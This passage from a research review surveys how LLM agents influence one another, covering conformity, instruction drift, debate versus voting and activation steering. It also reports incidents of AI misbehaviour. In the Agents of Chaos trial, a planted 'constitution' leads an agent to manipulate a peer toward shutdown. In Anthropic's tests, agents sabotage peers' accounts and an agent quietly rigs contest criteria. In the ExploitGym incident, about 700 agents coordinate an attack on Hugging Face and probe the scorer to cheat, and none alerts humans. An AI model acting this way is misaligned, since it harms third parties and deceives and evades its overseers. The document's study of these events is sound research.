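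Training can still change how a model acts under pressure. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied pressure from a user, which may differ from pressure from peers. Pandey looked for attention heads that respond to false statements. Attention heads are the components of a model that carry information from one part of a text to another. In twelve open-weight models, many of the same heads mattered both when the model judged an isolated claim and when a user pressed it to agree with one. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%). The heads had apparently helped the model resist the user.

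When Meta updated the later training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model between versions 3.1 and 3.3, agreement with false beliefs fell to about a tenth, but the shared heads remained. This suggests that the training changed how the model used the signal more than whether it had one. Training partly causes agreeableness and can partly adjust it, but the popular explanation, which blames human feedback alone, fits poorly with the one direct comparison with base models.

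### Instructions that lose their hold

An agent might also follow its peers because its original instructions now influence it less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French or always sounding joyful. To test an agent at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a set question and used a short program to score whether the reply still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, the agents followed their own instructions less and less as the rounds went on. They also gradually adopted their partner's instruction, which they could only have picked up from its messages.

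Li and colleagues then examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the instruction stayed nearly constant while the agent was writing and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention had spread evenly over the growing text, the share would have declined smoothly. They explain the drops with a simplified mathematical model, in which text that an agent generates stays close to its instruction in the language model's internal space, while text from a partner introduces new directions. On this account, a long conversation weakens instructions more than a long monologue does.

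To test the idea, the researchers changed the attention weights directly. Their method, split-softmax, raises the instruction's share of the attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. Agents then followed their instructions more closely. For the same loss of accuracy on a knowledge test, split-softmax did as well as or better than two alternatives, although one of them, repeating the instruction in the text, worked better in later rounds.

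These results support fading as a contributing cause, but they don't establish it. Amplifying an instruction would probably make an agent follow it more closely whatever had caused the drift. The published attention curves also come from one head in a model smaller than the one that drifted. Later experiments on role loss limit how much fading can explain. Luo and Laban's "self" and "partner" labels eliminated echoing without shortening the conversations, and the role reminders that Shekkizhar and colleagues inserted every few turns made the problem worse. In both cases, confusion about who was speaking seems to have mattered more than distance from the instructions.

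### Inside an agent that gives in

All these experiments compare inputs with outputs. To find where in the model a peer's text takes effect, Kumarappan and Mujoo recorded Llama's internal state while it answered a question alone. They then inserted that state into a run where peers gave wrong answers, at one of the model's 32 layers at a time. If they inserted it too early, later layers could still attend to the peers' text and change the answer. From layer 18 onwards, the inserted state restored 96% of the probability that the right answer had lost. The peers' text therefore acts mainly between layers 14 and 18, almost entirely through attention. Two further interventions suggest that the text suppresses features that are active in the model's ordinary reasoning, rather than switching on a separate mechanism for agreeing.

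Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, studied what remains of an agent's own reasoning after it gives in to its peers. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The agent might first answer Madrid, after which three scripted peers all say Rome, and nobody writes the word "Spain". As the agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou decoded its internal state with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a state disposes the model to produce.

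Their score is the share of readings in which the intermediate step ranked among the 100 most likely tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the step and the unrelated place ranked there equally often. They ran the test with the agent's first answer visible in its context and again with that answer hidden.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score after giving in, visible | Score after giving in, hidden |
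|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When their first answer was hidden, agents of all four models still computed the step that led to it while giving the peers' answer. They can't have copied the step from their earlier turn, so they must have worked it out again from the question. Llama's score of 0.03 doesn't show that the step was missing in the other condition. When Ni and Zou ordered agents to give a particular answer, three of the four models scored 0.04 or less, so a low score can also occur when an agent doesn't need to work out its own answer.

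A model may represent a step internally without that step influencing its behaviour. Ni and Zou tested this by strengthening the internal direction for the step in agents that had given in. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when the researchers strengthened an unrelated place. This had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results, so the evidence that the step affects behaviour is tentative even for the Qwen models.

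Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's first answer from it made it give in to its peers on 89% of questions instead of 8%, even though the peers' messages were the same. In a working system, a program that trims an agent's history to save space could cause such a change. Llama gave in less often when its first answer was hidden, so showing agents their earlier answers isn't a general remedy.

Steering a model's internal states may not block harmful changes of mind without also blocking useful ones. *One Axis, No Brake* pushed models' internal states along the direction that best indicated whether their first answer was right. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and useful revisions rose and fell together. A classifier that read the models' stated reasons for revising did no better than chance at telling harmful revisions from useful ones. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*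 (2026) found something similar in Llama-3-8B. The model's internal state before a reply predicted fairly well whether it would agree (0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but steering the model away from agreement had non-specific effects.

### One report counted several times

Suppose the index is as likely to be missing as not, and the planner's report is three times as likely if it is missing. A reader of the report should put the odds that the index is missing at 3 to 1, or 75%. Three peers then pass the report on without checking anything. If the coder receives only their three messages and treats them as independent reports, it multiplies 3 × 3 × 3 and gets odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%. The correct figure is still 75%, because the peers would have repeated the report whether or not it was true.

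The error grows when the messages return to their source. If the planner counts the three messages as support for its own report, it reaches odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99%. About 25 in 100 such claims would be false, yet the group would be nearly certain of every one. This can happen without any agent being gullible, because each would be updating correctly if the messages were independent. But a chat log or shared note rarely records whether its author checked anything.

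Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment contains the closest test of this mechanism. When the three persuasive arguments appeared without names or a summary, Llama gave up its right answer on 35.75% of questions. Adding one sentence that said all three perspectives agreed raised this to 81%, although the arguments already made the agreement plain. Llama apparently treated this statement as further evidence, but the sentence could also have worked by drawing attention to the answer. In addition, no agent in the experiment relayed another agent's report.

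Models don't multiply odds in the literal way the example assumes. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that conformity in frontier models often changed little, and in many cases fell, when the number of invented participants rose from five to ten. The arithmetic behind double counting is sound, but experiments on language models support the explanation only indirectly. A direct test would give agents the same three messages and vary only whether each sender had checked the claim or copied it.

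There is better evidence that agents misread a group after its members have changed their behaviour. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, 80% of the group privately opposed the view under discussion. When asked privately after the conversation how many opposed it, agents underestimated the share by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Where the error was largest, agents believed that opponents were a minority. Each agent that conformed in public had given the others another reason to think the view was popular.

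Such a loop could move a group further than any single message. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that models readily adopted a group's answer when it was close to their own but hardly ever when it was far away. They suggest that a few agents could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, though their experiment didn't test a whole series.

### Mistakes that copies share

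Even when every agent checks a claim, the checks may fail together. *One Axis, No Brake* studied this in groups of agents that revised their answers after seeing one another's. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus in 71% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. The turning point was about 36% to 39% of agents correct at the start. Increasing group size from 6 to 24 agents did not help.

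If agents erred independently, larger groups would rarely start on the wrong side of that point. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time. A group of 6 would start with two or fewer agents right on about 7% of questions, and a group of 24 would start with eight or fewer right on about 0.02%. But if all the agents make the same mistakes, a group of any size starts wrong on 30% of questions. Real groups lie between these extremes. Group size made no difference, which suggests that the agents' errors were strongly related.

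The relation can arise even when the agents aren't copies of one model. Some questions mislead almost every model, perhaps because the same misconceptions appear in all their training data. *One Axis, No Brake* also tested groups of different models, which scored 60% to 66% when their best member scored 71% to 77% alone. We can't tell from these scores whether such groups did better than groups of copies. The value of disagreement is clearer. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a split one, and in Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests, one peer that argued for the right answer cut the rate at which Llama gave in by 54 to 73 percentage points.

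### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models debate mathematically, without persuasion, pressure or fatigue. Each agent keeps a count for each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, and this is also the probability that it gives that answer. In every round, it reads its own and its neighbours' answers and adds one to the matching count for each.

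Take five identical agents with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so that each believes the right answer at 60%. On average, three of the five will give it. The expected new counts are 9 and 6, which is 60% again. In a lucky round, all five give the right answer and the belief rises to 11/15, or 73%. In an unlucky round, only two do and it falls to 8/15, or 53%. Weighted by their probabilities, all the possible results average exactly 60%. In general,

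E[pₜ₊₁ | counts at round t] = pₜ,

where pₜ is an agent's belief in the right answer at round t. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

The result holds only if the average belief among an agent's neighbours equals the agent's own, as it does when identical agents all read one another. Choi and colleagues also prove that a combined measure for the whole group is a martingale when agents differ. The model also assumes that each answer is a random draw from the agent's existing belief. The answer contains no new evidence, but every reader adds it as a fresh observation, so double counting is built into the model. In the example, the total grows from 10 counts to 35 after five rounds, so the agents' beliefs become harder to change without becoming more likely to be right.

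Voting works differently because it combines errors that are still independent. In the example, a majority vote before discussion is right 68.3% of the time, even though each agent is right only 60% of the time. After one round of debate, the agents have all moved in the same direction, and a vote is right 67.5% of the time. Discussion left the average belief unchanged but slightly reduced the benefit of having five members.

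Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of one model. Averaged over the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a simple vote on the first answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Qwen's result depends heavily on the arithmetic benchmark, where the vote scored 99% and its best form of debate overall scored 76%. Without arithmetic, debate and voting are about level for Qwen, at 73.4% and 73.2%.

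Arithmetic also shows that real debate isn't always neutral. After three rounds in which every agent read all the others, Qwen's voted accuracy had fallen to 67%. Even if all five agents were right whenever the vote was right, and two were right whenever it was wrong, their average accuracy would be only about 80%, just below the 81% of a single agent. A realistic average would be well below that, so the discussion probably made the agents worse at arithmetic.

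### When discussion can still help

In the model, debate helps if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. If each right answer in the example added 1.5 counts and each wrong answer 1, the average belief would rise from 60% to about 63% in one round. Choi and colleagues took this advantage to an extreme by using the answer key to freeze every right answer once an agent gave it. Accuracy on formal logic questions then rose from 50% to 68%. Without the answer key, they told agents to keep answers that matched the previous majority, or had them adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. After five rounds of debate, these rules raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8%, both still below a vote with no debate.

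Other research looks for ways to favour the right answer without knowing it in advance. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer rises on average if agents give more weight to one another's more confident answers and those answers tend to be right more often. It also finds that more varied first answers improve the group's starting chances without changing how the debate proceeds from there. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains each agent to criticise what it reads, so that its private critique adds evidence for the right answer.

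Reasoning can play the same role. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) points out that an agent facing a unanimous group has only its own answer and theirs to go on. An instruction to resist makes it favour its own answer whether the peers are right or wrong. Working through the question again gives it a derivation that does not depend on the peers.

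Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that debate beats a majority vote under certain conditions, which seems to contradict Choi and colleagues. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) treats the two results as complementary. In Hu and colleagues' model, the expected accuracy of the next round is higher when some response strongly fits the correct underlying idea, so one agent's good argument can spread because of its content. In Choi and colleagues' model, an answer counts for the same amount whatever argument comes with it. Which model fits better depends on the task. A reader can recognise a good contribution in a proof or a piece of code, but usually not in a bare answer to a factual question.

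### Setting agency from inside the model

If internal states reveal something about how an agent will act, developers might measure and adjust its agency there. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to do this along three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently the agent keeps its preferences across tasks.
- Independent operation: how far it proceeds without human oversight.
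- Goal persistence: how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

For each dimension, developers would train a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal state into a score. They would then set a target score, and a controller would shift the state h along a direction v at selected layers,

h ← h + αv,

adjusting the strength α until the score reached the target. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". Regulators could use them to require tests before deployment, limit agency in sensitive fields or set an absolute ceiling, and insurers could use them to price risk.

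The paper contains no experiments on single agents or groups, and it states that the approach needs empirical validation. The basic technique works for some other traits. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses probes in Llama-3.3-70B to score and steer characteristics such as willingness to take risks, but this is a narrower target than persistence toward a goal over hundreds of steps.

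When agents work together, the sliders could have effects that their labels don't suggest. An agent with its independence turned down is supposed to ask for guidance more often. In a team, the nearest source may be another agent, so the setting could make it more dependent on its peers without involving a person in the decision. High preference rigidity might protect an agent from a bad argument but also stop it from accepting a good one, as happened with the steering in *One Axis, No Brake*. None of the three dimensions measures reach, so two agents with identical scores could differ greatly in what they can bring about if only one has a colleague that can edit the live database.

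### Why tests of single agents miss the group

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, write the difference between an agent and a group as two functions. At each step, agent i updates its internal state from what it observes, eᵢ, and what it receives from the others, dᵢ:

hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1)).

What it receives depends in turn on the states of all the agents:

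(d₁(t+1), …, dₙ(t+1)) = φₜ(h₁(t), …, hₙ(t)).

A test of one agent alone examines fᵢ without messages from peers. It doesn't show how fᵢ responds to different messages, and it leaves out φ, which determines who receives what. This is a position paper with no experiment, but a small example is enough to prove its point.

Five agents share a log. One posts a false claim unprompted, and the others repeat it once they have seen it from one, two, three and four agents respectively, so the claim spreads to all five. If the second agent instead needs to see the claim from two others, only the first agent ever posts it. A developer who tests each agent alone will see no difference between the two groups, because in both, one agent makes the claim and four don't. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used such thresholds in 1978 to explain why similar crowds can behave very differently.

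Tests of individual agents are still useful if they include peers. In the example, showing the second agent one copy of the claim would reveal the difference. *One Axis, No Brake* measured how single agents responded to panels and used those measurements to predict the turning point of its groups, without fitting anything to the group runs, although it treats the underlying model as illustrative. For some groups, individual tests can therefore predict the outcome if they record how an agent's answer changes with what its peers say. Accuracy and safety scores from solo tests don't contain that information. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* notes that one badly calibrated agent can leave a group less reliable than any of its members.

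Even a good measure of conformity can miss changes in a group's answers. Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely. With Qwen3.6-27B, the most common answer in each group was right 78% of the time after one round of discussion, 30% after two and 44% after three. Of the 648 agents that were right after the first round, 2 then adopted a peer's answer, while 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given. Ni and Zou could not attribute the drop to malformed answers. They did not test agents that kept answering without peers, so repeated questioning alone may have caused it.

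## Live trials and incidents

In a live system, an agent may keep its memory for weeks, hold its own email account, run commands on a real server and deal with many people and other agents in one day. Few experiments combine all of this, so observing live systems can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. But the observer usually has no baseline run, nobody assigns peers to agents at random, and the logs may have gaps.

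When two agents in such a system start doing the same thing, one may have influenced the other, or they may run on the same model, have the same instructions, or serve people who wanted the same result. A live case is evidence of a shift in agency only to the extent that one can rule out the explanations other than influence.

### Habits and warnings in a live laboratory

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on separate virtual machines in February 2026. Four (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the model Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a human owner, lasting memory and access to a chat server, and could edit its own instruction files. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. The paper describes eleven representative cases and several attacks that didn't work.

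In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in Ash's memory. The researcher could still edit the document, so every later edit became an instruction to Ash. One edit added a holiday on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check what day it was, Ash sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email to get it to shut down.

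Ash also gave Jarvis the link and explained the rules. Shapira and colleagues call this unprompted because neither the researcher nor the document had told Ash to do it, although they also write that other agents had asked about the constitution. The case shows how one agent's rules can enter another's context. The paper doesn't report that Jarvis followed them or that Flux shut down, so there is no evidence that either recipient changed its behaviour.

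A useful skill spread more successfully. Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers, and the researchers prompted it to teach Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the paper site blocked its requests. Mira reported the problems, Doug suggested another address, and the download worked. Comparing this result with Mira's earlier failed attempts gives a rough measure of how much Doug's help extended what Mira could do, though Mira might have found the address by itself with more time.

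In another exchange, one agent warned that its peer had complied with a researcher's social engineering (manipulating someone into giving access or information). The two then agreed on a joint safety policy. A peer's message can therefore make an agent more careful, at least in its stated plans. Nobody tested how the warned agent would have handled the next such request without the warning. Shapira and colleagues also saw agents share knowledge unprompted, and act on it, during a failed attempt to access the agents' configuration files.

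An agent can also stop a harmful message before other agents have to judge it. One agent refused to publish a fake system update containing hidden instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. But when a researcher posed as the owner of an agent named Ash and reported an emergency, Ash emailed a false accusation to its entire contact list.

Human steering is the main rival explanation in this study. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for instructions even when told to act on their own. Shared models are a second rival explanation, because Doug and Mira ran on one model and Ash, Flux and Jarvis ran on another. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. They also let untrusted people message the agents, against the agent software's advice.

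### Conflicting orders on one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) reports tests that fall between a live trial and a controlled experiment. The agents worked for hours with real tools, and Anthropic could repeat the same setup many times. In one test, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use, three copies of a model each had to translate the same Python program, stored on a shared server, into a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other.

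All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. The others were undoing their work, but only because each was following its own orders. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept stopping rival processes, and disguised code as another agent's. Disabling a peer's account directly limits what the peer can do and involves no message, so communication accounts for only part of what happened.

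In some runs, the agents explained their assignments to one another and then treated the conflict as a clash of instructions. Many apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, whereas most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout.

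It is unclear whether communication ended these fights, because the agents chose whether to explain their goals, and a model that tends to explain itself may also tend to stop fighting. The agents in Smith and colleagues' experiments likewise chose whether to attempt influence. A better test would tell the agents about one another's assignments in a random half of the runs. Each fight also involved copies of one model, so the results can't show whether a mixed group would have been as suspicious or as ready to make peace.

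An agent that agrees to a truce can lose its assignment. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a contest to see which language performed best. In one run, the agent working in Rust privately looked for criteria that would appear neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions under a rule that they had accepted but that one side had shaped to win.

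### Copies that act alike, and groups that find more

Anthropic's other tests show that copies of a model can easily seem to have influenced one another. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no assigned subject, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in separate runs can't have copied one another, so the shared model and instructions are the most likely explanation.

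Removing a private channel doesn't always stop agents from influencing one another. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings, which let them respond to one another through a shared result, as in Riedl's number game. Identical models might also settle on the same price separately, and the published account includes no comparison with agents that couldn't see the listings.

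The company also gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. But the independent agents had to search assigned sections of the code, while the group could search anywhere. About half of the group's flaws were outside the main directories where the independent agents were told to look. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so the freedom to choose where to look may explain more of the group's advantage than the forum does.

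A channel helps only if agents pass on what matters and their peers use it. In a further test, each of four agents held facts that the others lacked, while the facts they all shared supported the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the groups' errors were due to the exchange of information.

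### Recruitment on a hidden message board

The message board that prompted Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment with a shared store was part of an event that began in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. In this security test, each agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Many of the tasks were impossible, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas where other agents could read it.

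METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

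The agents soon divided up the work. One agent whose budget was running out passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

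It sent its most revealing requests to recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into tests that could ruin their own tasks. One recruit agreed, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The recruit's recorded reasoning includes the line "We should obey collective" and ends with a decision to go ahead, though METR couldn't confirm that it did.

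If the recruit went ahead, it gave up its own assignment for the group's and so clearly lost autonomy. The group could do more, because the board let the other agents learn from one agent's last act. An agent can't see for itself how the test scores its answer, because its run ends when it submits. METR concludes that the agents reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted them.

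Some of that effort rested on the mistaken belief that the scorer, the program that grades the agents, would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, and as far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not set up such a check. The belief came from a paper about ExploitGym, and agents repeated it to newcomers as fact. Since agents also read the paper themselves, it is unclear from the logs how much the messages added to their confidence.

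### Why so many agents joined

METR had an AI system tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. Each agent could be tagged with more than one motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
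| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR interprets this as an attack motivated mainly by curiosity about how the scorer worked and less by a desire to steal answers, but it did not check the tags in detail. Only a quarter of the agents appear to have joined because of a direct assignment. The other three-quarters may not have acted independently, since they had learned from the board that the attack was under way and might reveal something about the scorer. After an agent posted a working method, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

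Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued because it saw "peers doing it" and its own task was impossible. Another stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. In a third case, an agent considered emailing a stranger to ask for access to a dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. A peer objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent accepted the veto in its reasoning. So peers could restrain an agent as well as recruit it, but ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that tried.

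The shared model remains a strong alternative explanation for the agents' similar choices. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model and almost all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they had similar instructions. Copies of the same model, given the same kind of impossible task, might have made similar choices without persuading one another. METR could sometimes distinguish copying from independent invention. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes on the board independently, hours apart. A third looked at an existing mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention, which is direct evidence of copying.

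In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Messages that justified cheating may therefore have influenced them more easily. METR's transcripts come only from agents that used the board, so they offer no comparison with the tens of thousands that didn't.

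Training may also explain why agents deferred to strangers. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrating agent played an important role. No person directed the agents on the board, but developers may have taught them to accept assignments from a peer. Anderson also cites a UK AI Security Institute report that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs, so such coordination isn't unique to OpenAI's models.

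The records are unusually rich for an incident, but incomplete. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. At least 7% of the transcripts contain tool results that the agents had faked, apparently in small tests. There was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, which made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it described.

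### Millions of agents and little measurable influence

Agents on the hidden board had a common problem and could give one another useful information. Most agents on Moltbook, a public discussion site for agents that resembles Reddit, have no joint task. The site opened in late January 2026 and had about 2.6 million registered agents within weeks. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether interacting on the site changed what the agents wrote.

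Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared the agent's own posts before and after:

influence = S(posts after, target) − S(posts before, target),

where the target is the post the agent commented on and S is the average similarity of embeddings, calculated over a window of, for example, 20 posts. A positive value means that the agent moved towards what it had read. Some movement could come from news that everyone was discussing, so they made the same calculation for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The two sets of results largely overlapped, and both were centred on zero.

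Votes had no visible effect either. Li and colleagues checked whether an agent's next posts moved towards its most popular recent posts and away from its least popular ones. The posts did so no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. The site also had no lasting leaders, since the most influential agents changed from day to day. Li and colleagues call the pattern "interaction without influence" and suggest that what an agent writes about comes from its model or its initial prompt.

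These baselines make the study stronger than a simple count of replies, but it could still miss some influence. Agents probably choose to comment on posts similar to what they are already writing about. If an agent would otherwise have moved on to another subject, a comment that kept it on the same one could show up as no change. The test also measures only the subject of later posts, so it wouldn't detect an agent that changed its tone within one discussion or took an action elsewhere.

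*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month, looked at other outcomes and found more influence. After receiving many upvotes, agents posted more and their posts moved away from their declared personas. Agents also converged on the norms of particular communities, and early hostile posts were followed by more conflict in the replies. The increase in posting is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because votes can change how much an agent posts without changing its subject. The drift from personas is harder to reconcile with those results, although agents could drift without moving towards whatever earned votes. A provocative topic could also produce both the hostile posts and the conflict in the replies.

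Agents on Moltbook may not hold conversations at all. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that their activity may be a superficial imitation of human social media, without sustained exchange, or that any social behaviour among them may be very different from human conversation. An agent that comments once and never returns has little opportunity to be influenced by a reply.

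Human influence on the agents makes the results harder to interpret. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and how some people bypassed the site's checks to run large spam campaigns. In Shapira and colleagues' laboratory, the agent software inserted files of this kind into the model's context on every turn. If Moltbook agents work the same way, their owners' instructions may outweigh a comment they read once, in which case agents that seem independent of their peers would be relying heavily on their owners.

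*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports interviews in which owners said they gave their agents material, direction and limits but had little control over individual posts. One agent described the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine", though its owner had also configured how it would answer such a question.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate people's interventions from the agents' own activity by looking at when posts appear. Agents on the site run at regular intervals, but a person can prompt one at any time, which breaks the pattern. Timing can therefore help identify posts that someone triggered by hand, but it can't show how much freedom an agent had when it posted on schedule, because a person may have written detailed instructions for that post days earlier.
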